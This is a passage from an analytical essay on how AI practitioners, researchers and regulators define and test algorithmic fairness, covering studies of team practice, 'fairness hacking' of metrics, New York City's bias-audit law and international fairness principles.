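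In the second survey, about two-thirds of researchers preferred task-based definitions, whereas 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI to human thought or behaviour. The word "human" also appeared more often in the policy documents' definitions (62%) than in those researchers wrote (28%). Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

This is better evidence of a mismatch than anything available for fairness, because Krafft and colleagues applied the same categories to both sides. But only 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, and the two people who classified these initially agreed on just 56% of them. Some of the policy documents also came from companies and research institutes, so the comparison isn't purely between researchers and governments.

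Krafft and colleagues also asked researchers about particular technologies. Despite their different definitions, 93% agreed that the voice assistant Siri is AI, and none thought that binoculars are. Most (80%) also classed automated licence plate readers as AI, although earlier research had found that city employees did not. Officials who relied on their own understanding of the term could therefore fail to apply a law on AI to these devices.

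To bridge the gap, Krafft and colleagues recommend the OECD's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A shared definition of fairness would be harder to write, because people would have to agree on whether 24 or 45 members of group B should get an interview, which they don't need to do to agree that the hiring tool is AI.

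### Two groups that seldom meet

In March 2026, Stanford Law School hosted a two-day closed conference on AI and antidiscrimination law. Banks and colleagues describe its participants as "two groups that rarely engage with each other". One group was AI researchers and people from technology companies, and the other was law professors, civil rights lawyers and heads of nonprofits. According to Stanford Law School's *Mapping the Landscape*, one panel would touch on whether lawyers and technologists understand discrimination, measurement and proof in similar ways. Another part of the programme, *Foundations of AI and Antidiscrimination Law*, aimed to teach each group the basics of the other's field.

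The organisers evidently did not take a shared understanding for granted. But nobody recorded the sessions or attributed remarks to participants, so outsiders cannot tell how the panel answered its question. Three of the essay's four writers organised the conference, so their statement is informed, but it is not a measurement, and they had some reason to emphasise how rare such meetings are.

There is also some evidence of contact between practitioners and institutions. Eight of the practitioners in Pant and colleagues' paper on bias said that co-workers such as lawyers, senior engineers and testers could help them reduce it, and one described submitting models to an internal AI ethics team. Knowledge also spreads through publications. Banks and colleagues, who are mostly law professors, cite Chouldechova's work when they explain that a model usually cannot satisfy several fairness measures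 at once.

They add that disparate-impact law offers little guidance on how to weigh one disparity against another. An engineer who asks a civil rights lawyer which metric to use might therefore get a well-informed answer that doesn't settle the choice.

### Whose definition should move?

In their paper on bias, Pant and colleagues recommend two opposite remedies. The abstract calls for efforts to match practitioners' understanding with the definitions of companies and researchers. The final recommendation is that companies and policymakers write their definitions with practitioners, whose understanding the paper describes as more comprehensive.

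The case for moving practitioners closer to institutions is that a rejected applicant's rights should not depend on an engineer's idea of fairness. Practitioners are also an unrepresentative group to define fairness. In Jakesch and colleagues' sample, 2.2% of practitioners were Black, compared with 15% of the public sample. Training could help some practitioners, since six interviewees in the bias paper said they used resources such as GitHub, ChatGPT, blogs or Stack Overflow to deal with bias.

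One difficulty is deciding which definition to teach. Official texts disagree about access and whom to protect, and even researchers' terminology can be confusing. Boufaied and colleagues first treat "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as synonyms, then say a system is highly unlikely to achieve both.

The case for rewriting definitions with practitioners is that they know how systems fail. One interviewee in the fairness study had worked on a project that added artificial photos of people to its data. The model learned to tell the artificial photos from the real ones, so the extra data introduced a new bias. Most interviewees relied on data augmentation to make their systems fairer, and a company policy that only required teams to balance their data would encourage the same mistake.

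This kind of expertise is more useful for writing tests and guidance than for deciding what applicants are owed. It makes sense to teach practitioners the basic commitment to non-discrimination and to let them help rewrite the instructions for measuring it. Neither practitioners nor institutions should choose the metric alone, because the choice determines who is harmed by mistakes. Boufaied and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake agree on definitions suited to the context, which is sensible but leaves open who decides when they disagree.

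### How large is the mismatch?

The interviews are good evidence that practitioners and institutions describe fairness in different words, but their basic commitments seem to differ only slightly. About half of Pant and colleagues' interviewees gave answers close to official ones, and about another quarter differed mainly in how they categorized ideas. When Jakesch and colleagues supplied an official-sounding definition, practitioners valued fairness about as much as the public did, or more, depending on the question. This judgement warrants moderate confidence, though volunteers interested in ethics probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

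A minority of practitioners do not understand fairness as non-discrimination, or confuse it with accuracy. The gap between them and institutions is large, since they could approve a system that would be unfair under nearly every official text. The samples are too small and too self-selected to estimate what percentage of practitioners this describes.

Much less is known about metrics and thresholds. Practitioners rarely name a metric, and the official texts rarely require one, so there is little to compare. None of the surveys gave engineers and regulators the same records, such as the hiring tool's, and asked both groups whether the system was fair. The two groups might disagree sharply, but engineers might disagree just as much among themselves.

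## How much does fairness work vary between teams, and do differing definitions cause it?

Teams that build AI systems differ greatly in how they check for fairness. Some have staff who test each model for differences between groups, while others find out about a problem when a customer complains. Teams also differ in their deadlines, data, customers and legal advice, and there is better evidence that most of these cause the variation than that differing definitions of fairness do.

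### From improvised tests to dedicated staff

The best-known early evidence is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), for which Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Of those surveyed, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said theirs gave it none. Some teams released the product and waited to see whether, as one software engineer put it, "someone raises hell online". Others met to imagine everything that could go wrong with a product, and a few put fairness quizzes in their job interviews.

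Few teams measured fairness. Only about 70 survey respondents were asked about this, of whom 23% said their team had fairness metrics and 20% said it ran automated fairness tests. The interviews probably make the industry look better than it was, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press, and many interviewees were unusually motivated.

Holstein and colleagues left the meaning of "fairness" open, so differing definitions may have contributed to these differences. But many of the obstacles interviewees described were practical. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, then decided it was too unreliable to use. The team evidently wanted to compare groups but didn't know who belonged to which.

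Those findings are about eight years old. The most thorough update is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies. In studies from before 2023, most fairness testing was improvised, often by one committed person. Since then, many practitioners have described established in-house procedures, and some companies have created jobs for this work. The comparison is mostly between different people at different companies, but for one of the studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

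Progress on fairness has been uneven. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to make time for fairness work. Deng and colleagues report that organisations in regulated fields such as finance and human resources often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Little of this evidence comes from outside the West, and only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

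### Who chooses the metric

Surveys show that teams differ, but not how a team designs its fairness test. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams planned a test of their own product in workshops. Each had to decide what good performance meant, choose a metric, name the groups most at risk and work out where to get the data.

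Some teams chose a metric easily because a standard one existed, such as word error rate for speech recognition. Other teams argued at length about which metric to use. One team usually judged its text-prediction feature by how often users accepted its suggestions, but a member thought this revealed little about harm. The team had invented a new metric for the quality of the output and the severity of its failures.

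The sharpest dispute was in a team building a fraud detector. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, the business side objected to flagging almost every client, and the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight". That dispute was about overall performance, but when the workshop turned to fairness, the team couldn't choose a metric without consulting the same parties again. Its technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customers were companies that ran money-transfer platforms. People whose payments the system might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

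The case shows that competing ideas of what a system is for can affect how a team tests it. It also suggests that a developer's own definition of fairness may have little influence when a paying customer defines it differently.

Teams also struggled to choose which groups to compare. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that, when software grades writing, the important comparison might be between native and non-native speakers rather than between ethnic groups or genders. The teams in the workshops wanted advice from affected people and outside experts, but most had no process for getting it and suggested relying on their own members' experiences instead.

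The teams had little time for fairness work. "We are being asked to ship more faster," said one product manager. Madaio and colleagues encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none did. This is stronger evidence of time pressure than a general complaint about deadlines, because the teams had volunteered for the study and already had a plan to work on.

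In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about how a company's culture and structure help or hinder responsible AI. Madaio and colleagues cite the study as finding similar problems with incentives, since companies tend to reward shipping a product more than checking it for fairness.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) studied the variation by giving 30 practitioners the same task in 2022, which was to develop a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two and then did a second, similar task.

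Before the tutorial, these ten people did not readily think about the fairness of their models. Afterwards they discussed different metrics and possible remedies, but six of them used the toolkit uncritically. For instance, they ran every metric it offered without asking what each one meant, or accepted a model because an arbitrarily chosen number looked good. Four of the nine people with moderate experience of fairness did the same, as did two of the eleven with the most. Which toolkit they used made no notable difference. Contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams seemed to matter more, as all ten participants who had spent time with them judged metrics by whether they suited the case.

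Everyone had the same data and instructions, so differences between projects cannot explain these results. Differences in knowledge and training, including knowledge of several definitions of fairness, probably can. But the ten newcomers all did the task without a toolkit first, and the interviewers' questions also made them think. One said the conversation had changed his view more than the toolkit had. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which factors caused the differences.

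### How far a score can move

Even if every team agreed on a metric, they could still get very different results, as Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) showed with US census data in *One Model Many Scores*. They used models to predict whether low-income people under 65 had public health insurance, and judged each model by its equalised odds difference. This is the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

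They first varied how they built the model. Nine choices, such as whether to include race as an input and how to group incomes, gave 61,440 combinations, and their fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Many models with similar overall performance had very different fairness scores. The most important choice was one few engineers would think of as a decision about fairness, how to split the data into training and test sets. It alone explained about 38% of the variation.

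They then left each model alone and varied only how they evaluated it. There were three choices:

- compare every racial group separately, or compare White people with everyone else
- include all racial groups, or leave some of them out
- use all the test data, or only part of it, such as one county or US citizens

Together these gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% the best score was 0 and the worst was 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored a poor 0.638 on the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 on another.

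An auditor's choice of groups can hide a gap. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 80% of qualified White applicants, 90% of qualified Asian applicants (72 of 80) and 40% of qualified Black applicants (8 of 20). The largest gap between groups is 50 percentage points. If the auditor combines the Asian and Black applicants into one group, the tool recommends 80 of 100, the same rate as for White applicants, so the audit shows no gap.

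The figures from Simson and colleagues probably exaggerate how far honest auditors would disagree. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, and a rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100% by chance. Some of the 28 evaluations would also be hard to defend, and the researchers strongly discourage leaving groups out. But an ordinary choice can change the verdict too, as pooling the applications did for the pymetrics hiring models.

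Exploiting this freedom to make a model look fair is called "fairness hacking". One method is to compute many metrics and report the most flattering. The developer of the hiring tool with 100 applicants in each group could do this by reporting its perfect score on equalised odds and omitting its four-fifths ratio of 0.53. Simson and colleagues demonstrated another method, which is to keep the same metric but change how the model is evaluated. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A team could also do it by accident, for example by dropping small groups because their numbers look unreliable. Simson and colleagues propose running all the plausible evaluations and examining the whole range of scores. They showed that fairness hacking is possible, but not how often companies do it.

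Teams can also disagree about what a score means. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google and two US universities, equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities. The researchers recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about how the data arose. Two teams with the same definition, metric and score could therefore reach different conclusions about fairness if they explain the disparity differently.

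### New York's common metric

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a natural test of whether a common metric makes practice more uniform. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

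The law's metric is the impact ratio, which in its basic form is the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. An independent auditor calculates it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish the result, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.53 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

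For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

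These numbers are low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot check it. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. A missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law, was exempt or had no such tool, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

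The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who worked in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

A likely reason is legal risk. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could far exceed the fine for not publishing, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer not to publish. The researchers cannot prove that this happened, but it would explain both the small number of audits and their good results. If they are right, the common metric gave employers with poor results a reason to hide them.

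Employers and auditors also had discretion over the audits themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some historical data if they disclose this, and can pool their data with that of other employers using the same vendor's model, which may hide failures at a single company. The rules also let auditors leave out groups making up less than 2% of the data. Published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

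Enforcement did little to reduce the variation. In December 2025, after examining the department's work, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that in a review of 32 companies the department found one case of potential non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, though these are the employers a regulator most needs to find. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department also did little to look for violations on its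 own initiative, but has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

New York's experience is good evidence that a common metric is not enough to produce uniform practice. It is weaker evidence on whether definitions matter, because the law specified how to calculate the metric without defining what value would be fair, and the researchers could observe only what employers published, not how developers built the tools.

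### Rival explanations

Several causes could make two teams behave differently even if their members defined fairness in the same way.

| Cause | How it changes practice | Main evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadlines and staffing | One team has time to test and another doesn't | More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues mention low priority for responsible AI | Mostly practitioners' own accounts |
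| Missing demographic data | A team can't compare groups it can't identify | Privacy rules and customer contracts restricted teams in the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues | Some teams may never have asked for the data |
| Client demands | The customer chooses the metric | The fraud-detection team | One detailed case |
| Legal advice | An employer withholds a poor result | Auditors' accounts of clients who did not publish | Second-hand, and about disclosure |
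| Weak enforcement | Skipping an audit carries little risk | The Comptroller's 17 cases against the city's one | About disclosure, and only one city |
| Lack of training | A team misuses or misreads a metric | The identical task set by Balayn and colleagues | Hard to separate from definitions |

Missing demographic data has the clearest effect. A team that doesn't know which applicants are women cannot compute selection rates by sex, even if it favors demographic parity. In the workshops, some teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer demographic data. One participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

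Deadlines and staffing are the most widely supported explanation, with more than 120 studies reporting them. That count is less conclusive than it looks, because researchers who ask about obstacles will tend to hear about time and money. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit that they don't know which metric to use. More than 120 of the studies also found that practitioners lacked expertise or training.

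These causes are hard to separate from definitions. A team that thinks fairness means overall accuracy has no reason to collect data on race, so its missing data may result from its definition. Missing data can also shape the definition, if a team comes to define fairness by the only number it can compute. Client demands are partly a matter of definitions too, but the client's definition prevails.

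Developers' personal definitions of fairness probably explain less of the variation between teams than the time, data and authority developers have. In Pant and colleagues' study, practitioners with different definitions reported similar strategies, which supports this. The judgement is tentative because none of the studies compared how much each factor contributed.

### What a better study would need

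Even well-conducted interviews cannot isolate the effect of definitions on fairness work. People who define fairness differently usually also differ in training, employer and type of product, and they may describe their own work inaccurately.

The samples are also too small to show whether differing definitions affect fairness work. In Pant and colleagues' interviews, three of the ten people who defined fairness as the absence of bias tested their systems for bias, compared with seven of the thirteen who defined it by listing good qualities. If that difference were real, a study would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance.

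An experiment would better show whether differing definitions cause the variation. Researchers could give several hundred practitioners the same applicant records, demographic data, toolkit and deadline, and ask each to build a screening model. They would randomly assign each person either no definition of fairness or one of several, such as equal selection rates, equal error rates or overall accuracy. They would then record which tests people ran and how the finished models scored on a range of metrics. The researchers would have to set the evaluation plan in advance to avoid fairness hacking themselves.

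Such an experiment could also assign deadlines at random, giving some people two hours and others two days. This would show whether the definition or the deadline affects the models more.

Assigning definitions to participants would test the effect of an instruction, which is useful to a company writing a policy. But Pant and colleagues' conjecture is about how developers themselves understand fairness. To test that, researchers could teach a random half of the participants a different understanding of fairness, check that their views had changed, and then give everyone the same instructions. Balayn and colleagues expect experiments on such human factors to be difficult because the factors interact and are hard to measure.

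Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. A laboratory experiment would leave out customers who choose the metric and lawyers who advise against publishing. To include them, a company would have to assign definitions at random to its real product teams and let researchers track the systems until release.

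## How did institutions agree on fairness principles without agreeing on a definition?

Governments have agreed on fairness principles for AI several times since 2019, in one case nearly all of them, but they have never agreed on a definition of fairness. Pant and colleagues suggested that differing definitions may hinder universally accepted principles. So far they mostly haven't, because the drafters left the definition out. This made the principles easy to sign, but it also limits how much signing them means.

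### What the reviews of guidelines counted

Organisations published so many AI ethics guidelines after 2016 that researchers began to review them in bulk. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. No principle appeared in all 84, but justice or fairness appeared in 68 (81%), second only to transparency, which appeared in 73.

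The count of 68 is generous because Jobin and colleagues put bias, discrimination, equality, inclusion, diversity, access, redress and the right to challenge a decision under one heading. A company that promised to clean up its data and a ministry that promised people an appeal would both count as endorsing fairness. Public bodies particularly emphasized AI's effect on jobs, while private issuers mentioned discrimination significantly less often than fairness or bias. This may be because people can sue over discrimination, and bias sounds more like an engineering fault.

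Later reviews found much the same. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), Thilo Hagendorff found justice in 77% of the 21 guidelines he selected, and Fjeld and colleagues (2020) found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 of theirs. Corrêa and colleagues thought that small samples of well-known documents could not show whether a consensus exists, so they analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. They identified at least 17 recurring principles, and justice was on the list they started from.

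Documents can appear to share a principle but differ on what it means, as an example from Fjeld and colleagues shows. A Chinese white paper from 2018 suggested that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to give. An Indian discussion paper called for the public to become aware enough to give real consent. A reviewer counting principles would record both as endorsing privacy.

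The samples also lean towards rich countries and European languages. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues found, 34 came from the US or the UK, and none from an African or South American country acting on its own. Jobin's team included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, while Corrêa and colleagues covered English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Neither team would therefore have found a guideline available only in Chinese or Arabic.

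Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines agreed on the names of principles but differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. They warned that these differences "may undermine attempts to develop a global agenda for ethical AI". Pant and colleagues made a similar conjecture five years later. Governments' behaviour since the warning provides a test of it.

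### Who has signed what

A month after Jobin and colleagues finished collecting documents, 42 countries adopted the OECD's AI principles. In June 2019, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia as well as the US, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its recommendation in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments have also issued joint statements at AI summits, including in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

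| Text | Who accepted it | Is it binding? | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD principles, 2019 | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, counting the EU | No | Fairness, as one of several human rights and democratic values |
| G20 principles, 2019 | G20 members | No | Much the same as the OECD's |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states | No | Fairness, non-discrimination and access |
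| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The US, the UK and the EU were among the first signatories | Yes, for parties that ratify it | Equality and non-discrimination |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | No | Inclusive AI and smaller digital divides |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | Wider access to AI and its benefits |

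The US was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The best-known refusals came in Paris, where neither the US nor the UK signed the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. Neither government said it objected to a definition of fairness. The US administration, which was closing down diversity programmes, may have disliked the word "inclusive". That would give the conjecture some support, but the US signed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

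The two summit texts are mainly about who gets to use AI and benefit from it, particularly in poorer countries, which is a different subject from whether a hiring tool treats two groups of applicants alike. A government that would reject a rule on selection rates can still promise to narrow digital divides, so the summits are weaker evidence of agreement on fairness than the number of signatures suggests.

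Institutions also risk little by signing a non-binding text. The 193 member states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation include many with poor records on discrimination, and their approval is weak evidence of what they will do. Still, Pant and colleagues' conjecture was only about whether institutions could reach accepted principles at all, and the record clearly contradicts it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

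Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described in the 1990s how people can settle a practical question without settling the theory behind it. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, three judges may all rule that a dismissal was unlawful, one because she values free speech, another because of a precedent and the third because he thinks the employer acted in bad faith. They need to agree on the result, and trying to agree on the reasons might prevent that agreement.

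*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy. Some scholars worry about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, while others worry about much more powerful future systems. The two camps could support the same policy against AI-generated disinformation, for instance, without agreeing on why it matters. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit questions that are urgent in practice and unlikely to be resolved in theory soon. The definition of fairness seems to meet both conditions.

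Stix and Maas cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an agreement of this kind. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher involved in UNESCO's discussions at the time, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, provided nobody asked them why.

But Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people share a general principle and disagree about what it requires. For example, people who all favour racial equality may be bitterly divided over affirmative action. Most fairness principles for AI are agreements of this second kind, because the signatories have accepted the word "fairness" without settling whether any particular system is fair.

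Stix and Maas warn that a sloppy agreement may settle on values so broad that nobody can act on them. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because the parties stop discussing their differences openly and still have no usable policy. They advise agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

New York's impact ratio comes closer to what they recommend. A civil rights lawyer, an economist and a cautious employer could all support publishing the same calculation for different reasons. The lawyer might want equal outcomes, the economist might suspect that a large gap means employers are overlooking good workers, and the employer might want to find problems before a court does. But the city did not set a minimum ratio, and those differences would have started to matter if it had.

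The Council of Europe's convention instead requires parties to respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", so much of the meaning comes from each party's existing law. This is more precise than a promise of fairness alone, because lawyers in each country can look up what it requires, but the requirements may differ between countries.

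### One sentence, two metrics

Suppose two states, Norland and Westmark, are negotiating the sentence "AI systems should be fair and should not discriminate". Norland's courts compare people with the same qualifications, so its officials understand fairness as equalised odds. Westmark kept group B out of good schools for generations, and its law requires comparing the share of each group that gets an opportunity, so its officials have the four-fifths rule in mind.

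Each delegation checks whether the fairness principle would force a change in its own law and finds that it wouldn't. Neither asks which metric the other side uses, because asking could only endanger the agreement. Both states sign in good faith.

After the two regulators return home and write their guidance, a vendor offers both countries the hiring tool that screens 100 applicants from each group. The tool passes in Norland because it recommends 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, but it fails in Westmark because group B's selection rate is 53% of group A's.

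The vendor might look for a single tool that satisfies both regulators. Let t be the share of qualified applicants it recommends and f the share of unqualified ones. Norland requires t and f to be the same in both groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, so the selection rates are:

Group A: 0.5t + 0.5f

Group B: 0.2t + 0.8f

Westmark requires group B's rate to be at least 80% of group A's:

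0.2t + 0.8f ≥ 0.4t + 0.4f

**f ≥ t/2**

The tool would have to recommend unqualified applicants at least half as often as qualified ones. If it still recommended 80% of the qualified applicants, it would have to recommend at least 40% of the unqualified ones, or 52 people instead of the current 13. Few employers would buy such a tool, so the vendor would more likely sell two versions, one for each country.

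Norland and Westmark share a principle despite their disagreement, and fifty more states could still join them. But the disagreement burdens the vendor, which has to maintain two products, and applicants, whose chances depend on which side of the border they live on.

### The disagreement comes back

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that agreement on vague terms such as "fairness" hides political and ethical conflict that emerges only when people try to apply those terms. He expected that developers in different sectors would "almost certainly" arrive at conflicting practical requirements as they worked out what the principles meant. He adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules derived from it, because each step from principle to working requirement involves a new value judgement.

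Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles. He thinks principles work better in medicine for four reasons. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient legal duties. They have a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to stricter standards. They have ethics committees and similar bodies to turn principles into decisions, and they can lose their licences. AI developers had little of this in 2019. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the code of ethics of the ACM, a leading computing association, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions.

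Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine supports his doubts about principles, but it doesn't show that AI needs a shared definition of fairness. He notes that people disagree a good deal about what "health" means. Medicine manages because it has institutions that decide hard cases and punish bad conduct. With similar institutions, AI developers might also manage without agreeing on what "fairness" means. Some of what he found missing now exists, notably binding AI law in the EU.

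In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) survey how their own fields and some neighbouring ones use the word "fairness", and show how easily specialists talk past one another. To a lawyer, a fair decision may be one that the person affected had a chance to contest. Many philosophers ask how a society should distribute opportunities. To an engineer who divides up network capacity, "fair" generally means in equal portions or in proportion to what each user requested. Machine-learning researchers usually mean one of the group or individual metrics. Some sociologists object that those metrics treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when societies construct it.

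A mathematical definition of fairness can also leave out things people care about. In the "cut and choose" method of sharing a cake, one person cuts and the other picks, so neither envies the other's slice. But Lee and Baykal, cited by Mulligan and colleagues, found that people may prefer a division they negotiated to one that is mathematically optimal, which suggests that having a say was part of what made the result fair.

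Mulligan and colleagues blame this kind of confusion for some of the bitterness of the COMPAS dispute, in which the two sides were often unclear about how they were assessing fairness. But the two sides' standards also conflict mathematically, so confusion was only part of the problem. Mulligan and colleagues drew on literature they knew and did not try to measure how often such misunderstandings occur. Their paper is good evidence that experts use "fairness" to mean many things, but it does not show that this has blocked an agreement.

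### Why the argument may never end

Mulligan and colleagues call fairness an "essentially contested concept", as does Mittelstadt. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in the 1950s for concepts whose proper use people will keep disputing, with good arguments on every side. His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

People use such a concept to praise things, so they have a reason to want it for their own side. It also has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. One person may call a country democratic because its elections are free, and another may disagree because most citizens have little influence between elections. A dictionary can't settle this, because each would say its definition had the wrong emphasis. More facts about the country might not settle it either.

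People disagree about what "fair" means partly because the word is a term of praise and combines concerns about merit, need, equal treatment and past wrongs. Even people who give weight to all of these concerns face trade-offs, as the impossibility theorems show. So it would be unwise to delay rules on AI until everyone agrees on what fairness is.

People can dispute a concept forever and still agree about many cases. Hardly anyone would defend an employer that threw away every woman's application unread. Norland and Westmark would both condemn a tool that recommended 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. Gallie also thought rivalry could be productive, since each side has to improve its case in response to the others. The dispute over COMPAS was unpleasant, but it is one reason engineers now know they have to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive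 values.

### What vague principles are good for

Some writers accept much of the criticism of shared principles but still see some use in them. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, describes the consensus on principles as fragile, because documents use slightly different terms and may not mean the same thing by them. But it argues that this common framework makes it easier to design AI together with the people it affects. For example, if a software company has promised fairness, a tenants' group that objects to the company's screening tool can start from that promise.

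*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, until more formal standards exist, a company's own auditors compare a system with the company's declared principles before release and treat any failure to meet them as a risk. A company that has promised to avoid unfair bias would then have to explain how it checked for it. The weakness is that the company both sets the principles and judges whether it has met them, which invites fairness hacking.

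Another approach is to give a vague international principle specific content by tying it to a national rule that judges already know how to apply. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), Duha Ali calls the UNESCO and OECD texts aspirational and unenforceable against a private company on their own terms. Ali then examines how much of their content US law already enforces, and matches their fairness principle to the doctrine of disparate impact. The principle would lose that content if the national rule were abolished, which is a real possibility in the US.

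Limited agreements can become stronger over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when states adopted it in 1948, but they turned most of it into two binding treaties in 1966, which came into force in 1976. This is the best precedent for optimists about AI principles, but the process took 28 years, which is a long time for people whom hiring tools are already turning down.

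Mittelstadt grants that vagueness may, at best, let people adapt an ethical requirement to its context. This flexibility is more valuable than he suggests, since even one company's products may need different fairness tests. His worry about vagueness is more persuasive when two developers making the same kind of decision choose different metrics because it suits them.

### Would one definition be desirable?

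*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that a common definition of fairness would be an improvement, so the lack of one may not be a failure. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 experts who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. The experts included computer scientists, activists and lawyers, and 24 of them lived in India. The researchers also analysed news reports, policy documents and uses of AI in the country.

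Their first finding was that data about Indians are often unreliable in ways that standard fairness methods don't expect. Those methods assume that each record corresponds to one person, but women in India often borrow phones, and men sometimes answer surveys for women in their households. In research that one interviewee described, women took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected a credit-scoring system to be biased against them. A bank that compared repayment by sex would attribute the women's repayments to the men, and even a well-chosen fairness metric would be wrong if it were computed from those records.

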